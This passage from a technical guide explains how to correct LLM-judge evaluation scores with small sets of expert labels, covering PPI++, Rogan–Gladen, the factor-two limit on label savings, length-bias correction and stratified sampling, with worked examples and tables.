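PPI gives a biased estimate when the human-labeled answers differ in accuracy from the test answers. Suppose the team has graded only its old model's answers, and 60% were right but the judge passed 66%. If the judge passes 78% of the new model's answers, PPI would subtract the six-point difference and estimate 72%, when the true accuracy is 80%. Rogan–Gladen would recover 80%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the test answers were 50% accurate and the accuracy of the calibration answers ranged from 25% to 75%.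 PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, and Rogan–Gladen was not.

The simulations gave the judge the same error rates on both sets of answers, however. Suppose instead that the old and new models are both 80% accurate, but the new one's mistakes are more plausible, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The new model's raw score rises to 80%. Corrected with the old error rates, it becomes 0.50 / 0.60, or 83.3%, and the team announces an improvement of 3.3 points that doesn't exist. In general,

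bias = (θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity) / J

where J comes from the old model's answers. The worse the judge, the more a small change in its behaviour distorts the result.

Fiedler shows how bad this can get with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and a judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the right option. The answer key took the place of expert grades. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the rest were used for testing. The shared correction used labels for Qwen only, to imitate a team that has graded its current model and wants to evaluate another without grading that one too.

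These are the results for the 717 biology questions with Mistral Large as the judge. The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the differences don't always match the scores exactly.

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
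| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels for each model | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put it well behind Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. The shared correction more than doubled the error. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction used 99% for both, so it counted the judge's extra rejections of Gemma's right answers as lower accuracy, then divided the gap by a J of 0.38.

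Giving each model its own labels stopped Rogan–Gladen from producing a confidently wrong result, but left its interval more than 100 points wide. The judge's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, so its verdicts on them were nearly useless. PPI++ got the right sign with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split equally between the models. Its estimate still overshot by ten points, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. Doubling the labels narrowed the interval to between +9.0 and +19.5, but the new estimate of +14.2 was little closer to the true value.

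The overshoot could be due to chance. PPI++ gives little weight to a judge this weak on Gemma's answers, so its estimate depends heavily on how the models happened to do on the calibration questions, and Fiedler split the questions only once. Repeating the experiment with many random splits would show whether the overshoot is systematic. The errors in the raw scores and the shared correction are harder to attribute to chance, because a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also produced them (−11.5 and −21.8 points, respectively).

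Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. On biology the difference was 0.29, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.46, which is a clear warning against using a shared correction. But a shared correction can still be wrong when the models pass this check. On mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the true difference between the models was only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, while PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference.

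The check also needs labels for both models, so sharing calibration no longer saves labels. Fiedler suggests that a team can share calibration in later evaluations once it has found that the judge's error rates are stable. That is reasonable for retesting the same models, but nobody has yet measured the judge's error rates on a new model.

Raw scores can also get a comparison right when the scores themselves are badly wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, but the true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Both scores were 39 points too high, so the errors happened to cancel in the difference. They would still have badly misled a team that wanted to know whether either model was fit for legal work.

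### Why high agreement is not enough

Many researchers check a judge against a sample of human grades, report good agreement, and then run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo tested this practice while building evalstats, a free software package that applies PPI++ to common statistical tests.

In the main simulations, the groups being compared had the same true quality, so every significant difference was a false positive. A sound test should give a false positive 5% of the time. Arawjo varied the judge's bias and noise, the number of items, the number of human labels and the type of score, in about 3.7 million trials across nine tests. The corrected tests had false positive rates close to 5%, while tests on raw judge scores often had much higher rates.

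Closer agreement between the judge and people didn't reliably reduce false positives. With most agreement statistics, the false-positive rate for scores from 1 to 5 was highest at values between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement. The rate returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because these statistics mostly reflect random noise. A judge with little noise agrees closely with people even if it gives one model's answers a small, constant boost, and the low noise makes that boost easy for a statistical test to detect.

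Results were better for pass-or-fail verdicts, where a higher Cohen's kappa went with fewer false positives. But a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time under strong bias.

Arawjo also gives an example with 860 real essays, written on four topics by students learning English. Six models graded each essay, and the average of their grades served as the judge's score. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, the judge's agreement with trained human raters was 0.66, which counts as substantial. A test on the raw judge scores found a significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. But the human raters' grades for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). On a five-point scale, the judge had marked essays on one topic about 0.15 points too high and those on another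 0.06 points too low.

The corrected test gave p = 0.31. Arawjo then repeated the analysis with 300 different random choices of the 30 essays per topic. The corrected test found a difference in 5% of them, about what chance would produce.

The same kind of bias can hide a real improvement. In a constructed example, a new prompt made a model's feedback shorter and better, but the judge gave longer feedback higher scores. Its raw scores showed no difference between the two versions. Correcting the scores with 15 human grades per version gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true 1.5.

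PPI still needs enough labels to measure the judge's error. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model, and evalstats gives no corrected results with fewer than 15. The team's 200 grades are plenty for its overall score, but ten per topic would be too few for evalstats to correct the topic scores.

Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. In a test of eight prompts on 20 items, ordinary bootstrap intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true difference 88% of the time instead of 95%, and a more elaborate version did so only 82% of the time. Having many judge verdicts doesn't solve this problem, because the correction depends on the much smaller number of human labels.

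### When the corrections fail

PPI guarantees an unbiased estimate only if the answers the experts grade are chosen at random. The judge in the previous section erred only on questions it couldn't solve, and it gave a model with 80% accuracy a raw score of 89.6%. Suppose the experts skip questions that take too long, and the judge can solve all the questions they keep. It would then agree with the experts on all 200 answers they grade. With no errors in that sample, neither PPI nor Rogan–Gladen would correct the score, which would stay almost ten points too high. The calibration data would not reveal the problem.

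Experts also tend to start with answers that come first in the file, fall in their own field, or drew a user complaint. Any of these habits can bias the correction. The team should draw the 200 at random before anyone reads them, and have the experts grade all of them, including the unpleasant ones. It can sample some kinds of answer more often than others if it knows each answer's probability of being selected and adjusts for it.

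The graded answers must also come from the population that the score describes. If users start asking different questions, the old grades may no longer reflect the judge's error rates. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of right answers changes, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. These often change too, because a judge that catches most mistakes on easy questions may miss them on hard ones.

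A less obvious mistake is to use the same grades to choose the judge and to correct it. If the team compares several judges or prompts on its 200 graded answers and keeps the one that agrees best with the grades, part of that agreement is luck. The correction will be too small and the interval too narrow. Arawjo compares this with p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result) and says that even casually reading the disagreements and adjusting the prompt counts. The team could use 50 grades to choose its judge and keep the other 150 for the correction.

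To compare two models, the experts should grade both models' answers to the same questions. Arawjo's paired tests require this, and they were also the most robust when the questions were not chosen fully at random.

All of these methods correct the judge towards the experts. If the experts pass wrong answers, the corrected score will include their mistakes.

### Limits on the judge's errors

With few labels, an estimate can imply implausible error rates for the judge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, prevent this by setting limits on the error rates. Their method looks for the combination of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity within those limits that makes the observed verdicts most probable.

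The limits can come from earlier tests of the judge, but Shen and colleagues take them from the human labels. With a uniform prior, the team's calibration set gives a 75% probability that the judge passes between 85% and 91% of right answers, and a 75% probability that it passes between 22% and 37% of wrong ones. Within those limits, the best fit is an accuracy of 80%, with the judge passing 90% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. The best fit is the same without the limits here, but they help when a smaller or less representative sample would otherwise put the fit outside them.

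The benefit is modest. On data about toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, or about 5% for a typical error. A version that fitted separate error rates according to the judge's confidence reduced the squared error by up to 30%. Both gains were largest with few labels. Wrong limits cause a bias that more data may not remove. The theoretical analysis covers only fixed error rates chosen in advance, so the evidence for estimating limits from the same labels is experimental.

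Limits on accuracy are much less useful when they are calculated without labels. Suppose a team knows from other work only that its judge's sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. A raw score of 78% is then compatible with any accuracy from 69% to 89%, even if the judge has graded a million answers.

Sometimes the team only needs to know whether accuracy is above a certain level, such as 70%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns that requirement into a threshold for the raw score. Given the estimated error rates, a model with exactly 70% accuracy would get a raw score of 70.6%. Allowing for chance in the 4,800 verdicts raises the threshold to 71.7%, and allowing for uncertainty in the error rates, which come from only 200 answers, raises it to 75.2%. The team's model scores 78%, so it passes. The test has at most about a 5% chance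 of passing a model whose accuracy is 70% or lower.

Tests based on PPI detect good models more often than this one. Feng and colleagues accept the lower detection rate because their method shows how good the judge is and how good it would have to be. They also found that all the practical methods performed much worse than a test given the judge's exact error rates, which means that much of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating those rates.

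### What a judge's verdicts cannot reveal

A judge's pass-or-fail verdicts alone, with no trusted labels, are not enough to estimate its bias. The raw score is one number, but it depends on three unknowns: the model's accuracy, the share of right answers the judge passes, and the share of wrong answers it passes. A score of 78%, for example, fits a model with 80% accuracy and the judge used here, a model with 78% accuracy and a perfect judge, or a model with 60% accuracy and a judge that passes 95% of right answers and 52.5% of wrong ones.

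Comparisons between pairs of answers seem more promising, since they produce much more data. A common approach gives every answer a quality score and adds a term for the judge's taste for length:

strength of preference for A over B = quality of A − quality of B + c × (length of A − length of B) + position bias

The software then estimates c, the judge's length bias, and removes it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons contain no information about c. Lowering c by any amount and raising each answer's quality by that amount times its length leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The verdicts would therefore be the same whether the judge favours long answers for their length or the long answers are better. Comparisons can contain information about position bias, because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

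Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Even the largest sets, with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, contained no information about c. Software can still print an estimate because it assumes that quality and length are unrelated. Whether the correction helps depends on whether that assumption is true. On test items designed so that length was irrelevant to quality, the correction made five cheap judges much better at choosing the best answers. On a set of news summaries, where people tended to rate longer summaries higher, it made the choice worse. Several leading models showed no harmful length bias before correction, though some had only one to three tests.

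Another way to get the missing information is to write the same content at two lengths and ask the judge to compare the versions. If they are equally good, any preference that remains after swapping their order is for length. Xu and colleagues could measure c this way in every set where they tried it. But a person has to judge that the longer version is no better, and the test covers only length. It would not detect that a judge accepts wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

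The other option is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the length correction only if the corrected preferences agree with them at least as well as the raw preferences do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in tests on 60 sets of answers, which puts the risk below about 6%. But even with 40 trusted comparisons, it applied a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

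### What to disclose

A reader needs the raw score, the corrected score and the name of the correction. The team could write that its judge passed 78% of the answers without expert grades, and that PPI++ with 200 expert grades gives an accuracy of 80.1%, with a 95% interval of about 75.5% to 84.7%. The team should also say that the interval accounts for random variation in which answers were drawn and graded, but not for expert mistakes or the effect of a different judge prompt.

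The team should report the judge's sensitivity (89%, from 158 right answers), specificity (71%, from 42 wrong ones), and J (0.60, with an interval from about 0.46 to 0.75) beside the score. A reader who sees how wide that interval is will know not to reuse these error rates for another model without checking them. If the team compares two models, Fiedler asks it to report J for each, the difference with its interval, and whether the models shared a calibration set.

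Arawjo's checklist adds details that would let others repeat the work or find a flaw in it. These include the judge's exact version, settings and prompt, how the team picked the answers for grading, who the experts were and how they settled disagreements, and whether anyone used the same grades to tune the judge. If the graded answers were not a fully random sample, perhaps because the experts skipped 15 of those selected, the report should say so and give the number skipped.

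When J is low, or differs clearly between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of trying other estimators until one gives the desired answer. On the biology questions, the weaker claim would have been that the judge's verdicts could not show which model was better.

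## How many human labels a judge can save

PPI++ lowered the team's standard error from 2.8 points to 2.3. With expert grades alone, the team would have needed about 295 of them to be that precise, a number called the effective sample size. The judge saved the team 95 grades, worth about $3,200 at its experts' rates. That is far more than the judge costs to run, but the team still had to pay for the other 200 grades.

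### Why more verdicts stop helping

If the judge could grade an unlimited number of answers, the team would know exactly what share it passes, which is 78%. The team would still need expert grades to find out how many of the passed answers, and how many of the failed ones, are right.

The remaining uncertainty depends on how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. Without a verdict, the variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With this judge, 92.3% of the passed answers are right, so the variance among them is 0.071. Of the failed answers, 36.4% are right, so the variance among them is 0.231. The average variance over all answers is 0.106, or 66% of 0.16, so the verdicts account for the other 34%.

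That 34% is ρ² (rho squared), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For pass-or-fail verdicts,

ρ² = θ(1 − θ) × J² / (raw score × (1 − raw score))

which is 0.16 × 0.36 / (0.78 × 0.22), or 0.34. With unlimited verdicts, the expert grades only have to average out the remaining variance, so

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²)

The team's limit is the equivalent of 301 expert grades. The 4,800 verdicts it already has bring it to 295, so judging millions more answers would add about six.

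*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased estimator can beat this limit when the labelled answers are a random sample and the verdicts are pass or fail. PPI++ with the best weight reaches it. Chen and colleagues came to the same conclusion from large-sample theory. A team that wants more from its labels therefore needs a better judge or an extra assumption.

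Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan an evaluation in advance. If a team wants the precision of m labels and has M answers in total, Kim's formula can be rearranged to give

labels needed = m(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × m / M)

Our team would need 561 expert grades, combined with the judge's verdicts, to match 800 expert grades alone. No number of extra verdicts could bring the 561 below 531. The plan depends on an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study. If the true value were 0.2 instead of 0.34, the 561 grades and the verdicts together would be worth only about 680 expert grades.

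### The factor-two limit

The main theorem from Dorner and colleagues applies when the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. In that case, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective sample size.

The reason is that such a judge's complaints are weak evidence. Its agreement rate is the share of answers that are right and passed, plus the share that are wrong and failed. If this is no higher than the model's accuracy,

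θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × specificity ≤ θ

and moving the first term to the other side gives

(1 − θ) × specificity ≤ θ × (1 − sensitivity)

The left side represents the wrong answers that the judge fails, and the right side represents the correct answers that it fails. So at least half of the answers it fails are correct, and when it fails an answer, its verdict is no more likely to be right than a coin toss.

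The rest takes two lines. In a group of answers of which a share x is right, the variance is x(1 − x). Since x is at least one half among both the passed and the failed answers, this is at least (1 − x)/2. Averaged over the two groups, 1 − x is the model's error rate, 1 − θ. The variance left after the verdicts is therefore at least (1 − θ)/2, compared with θ(1 − θ) before them:

1 − ρ² ≥ ((1 − θ) / 2) / (θ(1 − θ)) = 1 / (2θ)

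The effective sample size grows by a factor of at most 2θ, where θ is the model's accuracy. This limit is 1.8 for a model with 90% accuracy and is never more than two.

Most judges fall well short of the limit. Here are three that all agree with the experts on 90% of answers from a model with 90% accuracy:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Factor | 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
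| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 200 |
| Misses some errors, fails some right answers | 95% | 45% | 1.2 | 243 |
| Catches every error, but fails as many right answers | 89% | 100% | 1.8 | 360 |

The middle judge is the most realistic. Out of 1,000 answers, it marks 45 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones as wrong.

The judge in the running example agrees with the experts on 86% of answers, and the model is right on only 80%, so the theorem doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general version: if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, the limit is 2/ε. Here ε is 14/20, so the limit is about 2.9, while the judge's actual factor is 1.5.

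### High agreement guarantees little

The table shows that a team can't predict from an agreement rate alone how many labels its judge will save. Even a judge with no bias may save none. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and the judge passes a random 95% of the model's answers. The judge agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time and its raw score is right on average, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. The team doesn't know that the bias is zero, and measuring the bias takes as many expert grades as measuring the accuracy directly.

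Youden's J is a better guide. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any judge with a positive J, ρ² lies between 4θ(1 − θ)J² and J. For the team's judge, those limits are 0.23 and 0.60. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the true ρ² was usually much closer to the lower limit.

Agreement is just as weak a guarantee for rankings. If a judge agrees with the experts at rate r, its mistakes could all go in the same direction, making the raw score it gives a model too high or too low by 1 − r. At 85% agreement, a model with 60% accuracy could score 75% while one with 85% accuracy scored 70%. Without further assumptions, the raw scores are sure to rank two models correctly only if their accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r), or 30 points at 85% agreement. For models two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

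This is a worst case, but a plausible kind of judge comes close to it. Suppose every question has two options, and the judge answers 80% of them correctly. Two better models get all of those right and some of the others too. On the questions the judge gets wrong, it marks a model wrong for answering correctly and right for repeating its mistake. A model with 85% accuracy therefore scores 95%, and a model with 95% accuracy scores 85%. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge like this always reverses the order of the better models. It also barely helps PPI, raising the effective sample size by at most 12.5%.

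Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but they share many mistakes. Llama 3 70B had 79% accuracy on MMLU. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers in place of the answer key, the ranking of the ten best models of July 2024 changed a great deal, although it did not fully reverse. The ranking stayed almost perfect when they instead used an artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random. The pattern of a judge's mistakes can therefore matter more for ranking models than the number of mistakes.

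### The experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench

To see how much real judges could save, Dorner and colleagues measured ρ² on existing benchmarks and used it to calculate the best possible factor. On MMLU, the judge answered each question itself, without reading the other model's reasoning, and a model counted as right if it chose the same option as the judge. This method is crude, but it tests the situation in the theorem, where judging is about as hard as answering.

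The factor was below two for every pair of models except when leading judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often far lower, and it stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was below two even when the strongest model in the experiment judged the weakest.

On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor stayed below two, though it came close for some models. This is about what we would expect from GPT-4's agreement rate. If two models are evenly matched and the judge's mistakes are balanced, 85% agreement gives a ρ of 0.70 and a factor of 1.96. The judges tested by Norman and colleagues (2026) agreed with the human votes on this benchmark 79% to 85% of the time, so by the same calculation they would save no more labels than GPT-4 did.

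A judge can also give a probability instead of a plain pass or fail, so that a verdict it is 55% sure of no longer counts the same as one it is 99% sure of. Dorner and colleagues tested this using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to the option each model had chosen. The factor rose for every model they evaluated, but it stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was better than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly worse. It rose just above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

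A version of the theorem covers these graded verdicts, but only for PPI, not for every unbiased estimator. It also requires a different measure of agreement, based on probabilities that match how often the answers are right. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping a model's full probabilities, instead of only its top choice, can considerably affect how efficiently human labels correct a statistical analysis. A team whose judge can report probabilities should keep them.

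### Savings measured in 2026

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured the savings for machine translation, where researchers have collected human ratings and automatic scores for the same texts for many years. To compare two translation systems, they calculated ρ² between the difference in the systems' human scores and the difference in their automatic scores. With plenty of automatic scores, ρ² is the fraction of human ratings saved. This table gives the average saving over all pairs of systems for the best automatic metric and for GEMBA, which prompts a language model to rate translations.

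| Test set | Best metric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 15.5% | |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 9.3% | |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 9.0% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 6.9% |

The largest saving, 18.6%, would reduce 200 human ratings only to 163, while a factor of two would reduce them to 100. Gao and colleagues also drew repeated samples to count how many ratings each metric actually saved, and the metrics with higher predicted savings did save more.

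These figures are low partly because comparisons are harder to predict than single scores. An automatic metric can often detect that a sentence is hard to translate, which helps it predict one system's score, but the effect of difficulty cancels out when both systems translate the same sentence. The average correlation with human scores was 0.27 to 0.43 for single systems, but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between systems. Using different sentences for each system was still worse overall, because it raised the variance of the corrected comparison by 11% to 167% on average.

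Noise in the human ratings also limits the savings, since even a perfect metric couldn't predict a rater's random variation. The metrics date from 2024 or earlier, so today's models may do better. Still, the figures give teams reason not to assume that a judge will double the value of their labels.

The savings can also look larger than they are when there are very few labels, because PPI++ has to estimate both its weight and its error bar from them. In simulations with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.7, Gao and colleagues' standard test gave false alarms 10% to 12% of the time instead of 5%. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which compares the actual result with results obtained by randomly reversing the differences between the systems.

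### When a judge can save more

The factor-two limit applies when the judge is no more accurate than the model. When checking an answer is much easier than producing it, a judge can grade more accurately than the model answers, and it can then save many more labels. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 96.4% on JudgeBench, which gives a factor of about seven if its mistakes are evenly balanced. But on questions that are hard for the best current models, the judge has no such advantage unless it can check answers against something like a program's test results or a reference answer, which is itself a label.

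Dorner and colleagues mention specialised judges as another exception, for tasks with plenty of human verdicts to train on. In the translation study, the best specialised metrics did save more than GEMBA, although still less than a fifth of the ratings. Specialisation also has to keep up with the models. Suppose a specialised judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, and keeps them as the models improve:

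| Model's accuracy | Factor | 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 | 1,053 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 746 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 507 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 362 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 234 |

When a model answers 99% of questions correctly, the judge catches nearly all of the ten wrong answers in every thousand, but it also marks about 50 right answers as wrong. To remain useful, the judge would have to become more accurate as the models do.

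The same limit can also apply to very hard tests, where models fail most of the tasks, because the theorem works with right and wrong swapped. On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects and the model judge accepted 17.9%. The judge must therefore have been wrong about at least 11.7% of the projects, whereas rejecting every project would have been wrong for only 6.25%. So the limit holds for this 2026 model, and the judge could at most have doubled the value of the human verdicts.

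Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The theorem applies to a panel's majority vote as it does to a single judge's verdict, so a panel can avoid the limit only if it is right more often than the model. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that correlated errors can make a large panel only as informative as a few independent votes.

The limit also assumes that every answer is equally likely to go to the experts. Sending them more answers from topics where the judge is unreliable can help, but Kim calculated that the extra saving was no more than about 13%, even when ρ² was 0.8 on one kind of item and 0.1 on the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it was barely 2%. Dorner and colleagues checked the 57 subjects of MMLU separately. Six had a factor above two when Claude judged GPT-4, a weaker model, and none did when GPT-4 judged Claude.

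Finally, a team could accept some bias. In the running example, the uncorrected judge score is about two points too low but has very little scatter. Its typical error is 2.1 points, slightly smaller than PPI++'s 2.3, so by that measure it is as accurate as about 370 expert grades. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only unbiased estimators.

But the raw score does well here only because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out when the model's accuracy is 80%. For a model with 60% accuracy, the raw score would be worth only about 66 expert grades. The team can't tell which case applies, since its 200 grades measure the judge's bias only to within about five points either way. It could find out from the judge's error rates in earlier tests, but it has the least reason to trust those rates for a new frontier model.

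## Choosing which answers to label

So far the team has picked its 200 answers at random. This means experts grade many answers that are almost certainly right, and an unlucky sample can contain too many easy or hard questions. Other information can improve the choice. If many models have already taken a test, their results show which questions separate strong models from weak ones. If a judge has scored the team's 5,000 answers, the team can make sure its sample has the right mix of high and low scores.

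### A few informative questions

The curve that Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing. Without their two extra terms, it is

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

where s is again the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates models. Take a weak model with s = −1 and a strong one with s = 1. On a question with b = 0 and a = 2, they succeed 12% and 88% of the time, so a single result is good evidence about which model gave it. If a is only 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%. If a is 2 and b is −4, both models nearly always succeed and the question is a waste of effort.

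*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used this theory to replace MMLU's 14,000 questions with 100. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes this method and a related one called anchor points. Anchor points groups questions that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together. It keeps the most central question of each group and weights it by the group's size, so a question that stands for 3% of the test counts for 3% of the score. The *tinyBenchmarks* method groups questions by their fitted a and b instead. It also uses the curve to predict the new model's results on the skipped questions, and blends the resulting estimate with the weighted score.

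*tinyBenchmarks* had an average error of under 2 points on MMLU. For a model with 65% accuracy, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.8 points, and reducing that to 2 points would take about 360 questions.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. They treated some models as known and others as new, and gave each method only 50 results from each new model. In one set of trials, they chose the known models at random, so the new models resembled them. In another, the known models were the worst half and the new ones were the best 30%, which is closer to a developer releasing a better model. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

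| Method, 50 questions | New models similar to known ones | New models better than known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Anchor points | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns from the known models how results on the 50 questions relate to the full score. For similar models, the regression with randomly picked questions beat *tinyBenchmarks*, so careful selection mattered less than how the method used the results. Searching 10,000 random sets for the best one reduced the error only from 2.9 to 2.7.

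For better models, the regression's error was about three times that of the plain average, because the data used to fit it included no models that good. Using more questions barely reduced the regression's error, which was still 11.1 points with 200 questions, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0 points.

AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) remains reliable because it works like PPI++, but uses predictions from the known models' results instead of the judge's verdicts. These predictions help less when the new model is less similar to the known ones. With 200 questions and better models, AIPW's advantage over the plain average was about 2%.

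Zhang and colleagues conclude that a plain average over twice as many random questions beats every method, even for similar models. Their average errors don't quite support this for similar models, where regression with 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points and a plain average over 100 had 3.3. The conclusion clearly holds for better models, where a plain average over 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 had 4.0.

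Selection methods have improved since then. Bowyer and colleagues choose questions whose results track the overall score without duplicating one another. With results from at least 30 earlier models, their method beat the others on right-or-wrong tests. But they advise against using it on models much better than the earlier ones, because such models may pass every chosen question. For those models, they too found that a PPI-style correction worked best.

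*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer comparison of seven methods on 70 benchmarks, also found that random samples do well. On the 44 text benchmarks, averaged over subsets of 2% to 50% of the questions, the error was 3.5 points for random samples, 3.7 for *tinyBenchmarks* and 6.5 for anchor points. However, random samples occasionally give a large error. Models tend to fail the same questions, so a sample that happens to be too easy raises all their estimated scores, and testing more models does not average out the error.

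Their own method, BestRand, runs a few cheap models on a pool of questions, draws many random subsets of the pool, and keeps the one where the models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. This lowered the average error on the text benchmarks to 2.9 points and made large errors rarer.

All these methods need other models' results on the same questions. Nobody has graded other models' answers to the team's 5,000 questions, so the team has to use its judge instead.

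### Stratified sampling by judge score

Stratified sampling divides the answers into groups and samples from each. The judge has to give every answer a score, such as its probability of being right, instead of only a pass or fail. The team then takes four steps:

1. Sort the 5,000 answers by judge score.
2. Cut the sorted list into ten groups of 500.
3. Pick 20 answers at random from each group for the experts to grade.
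4. Multiply the share of right answers in each group by the group's share of all answers, here one tenth, and add up the results.

The judge only groups the answers. The estimate uses only expert grades, so a biased judge can't bias it. If the judge were useless, the groups would be random and the estimate would be about as accurate as one from an ordinary random sample.

The table shows a possible outcome with the judge from the earlier sections. The team does not know the accuracies in the second column. The last column is not needed yet.

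| Group, highest judge scores first | Right answers | Variance of one answer | Grades in proportion to size | Grades in proportion to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.010 | 20 | 7 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.020 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.029 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.048 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.065 | 20 | 17 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.090 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 84% | 0.134 | 20 | 25 |
| 8 | 74% | 0.192 | 20 | 30 |
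| 9 | 45% | 0.248 | 20 | 34 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.188 | 20 | 30 |

The overall accuracy is 80%, so the grade of an answer picked at random from the whole list has a variance of 0.16. Some of that variance comes from differences between groups. Taking exactly 20 answers from each group removes this part, because the sample can no longer contain too many answers from the bottom of the list. The remaining variance is the average of the third column, 0.102, which is 36% less. The standard error falls from 2.8 points to 2.3, the same as the team would get from about 306 random grades. PPI++ gave the equivalent of 295 random grades using the same judge's pass-or-fail verdicts.

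### What correction and uneven quotas add

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more elaborate methods improve on this one, using four data sources that people had already fully labelled. Three (AlpacaFarm, Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3) record which of two replies people preferred. The fourth, AttributedQA, contains answers from 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions, with a human verdict on whether the cited evidence supports each answer. Liu and colleagues hid the labels, revealed only those each method selected, usually a quarter of them, and compared each estimate with the result from all the labels.

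Most of the gain came from the grouping. Without it, the average squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and more than twice as high for over half of the question-answering systems.

Adding a PPI-style correction to the ten groups helped very little. Even the best fixed correction, which Liu and colleagues could calculate only because they had all the labels, reduced the squared error by 1.00–5.27% more. Without groups based on judge scores, a linear correction reduced it by 5% to 38% on the preference data. Grouping and correction both use the judge scores, which vary little within a group, so a correction adds little once the answers are grouped.

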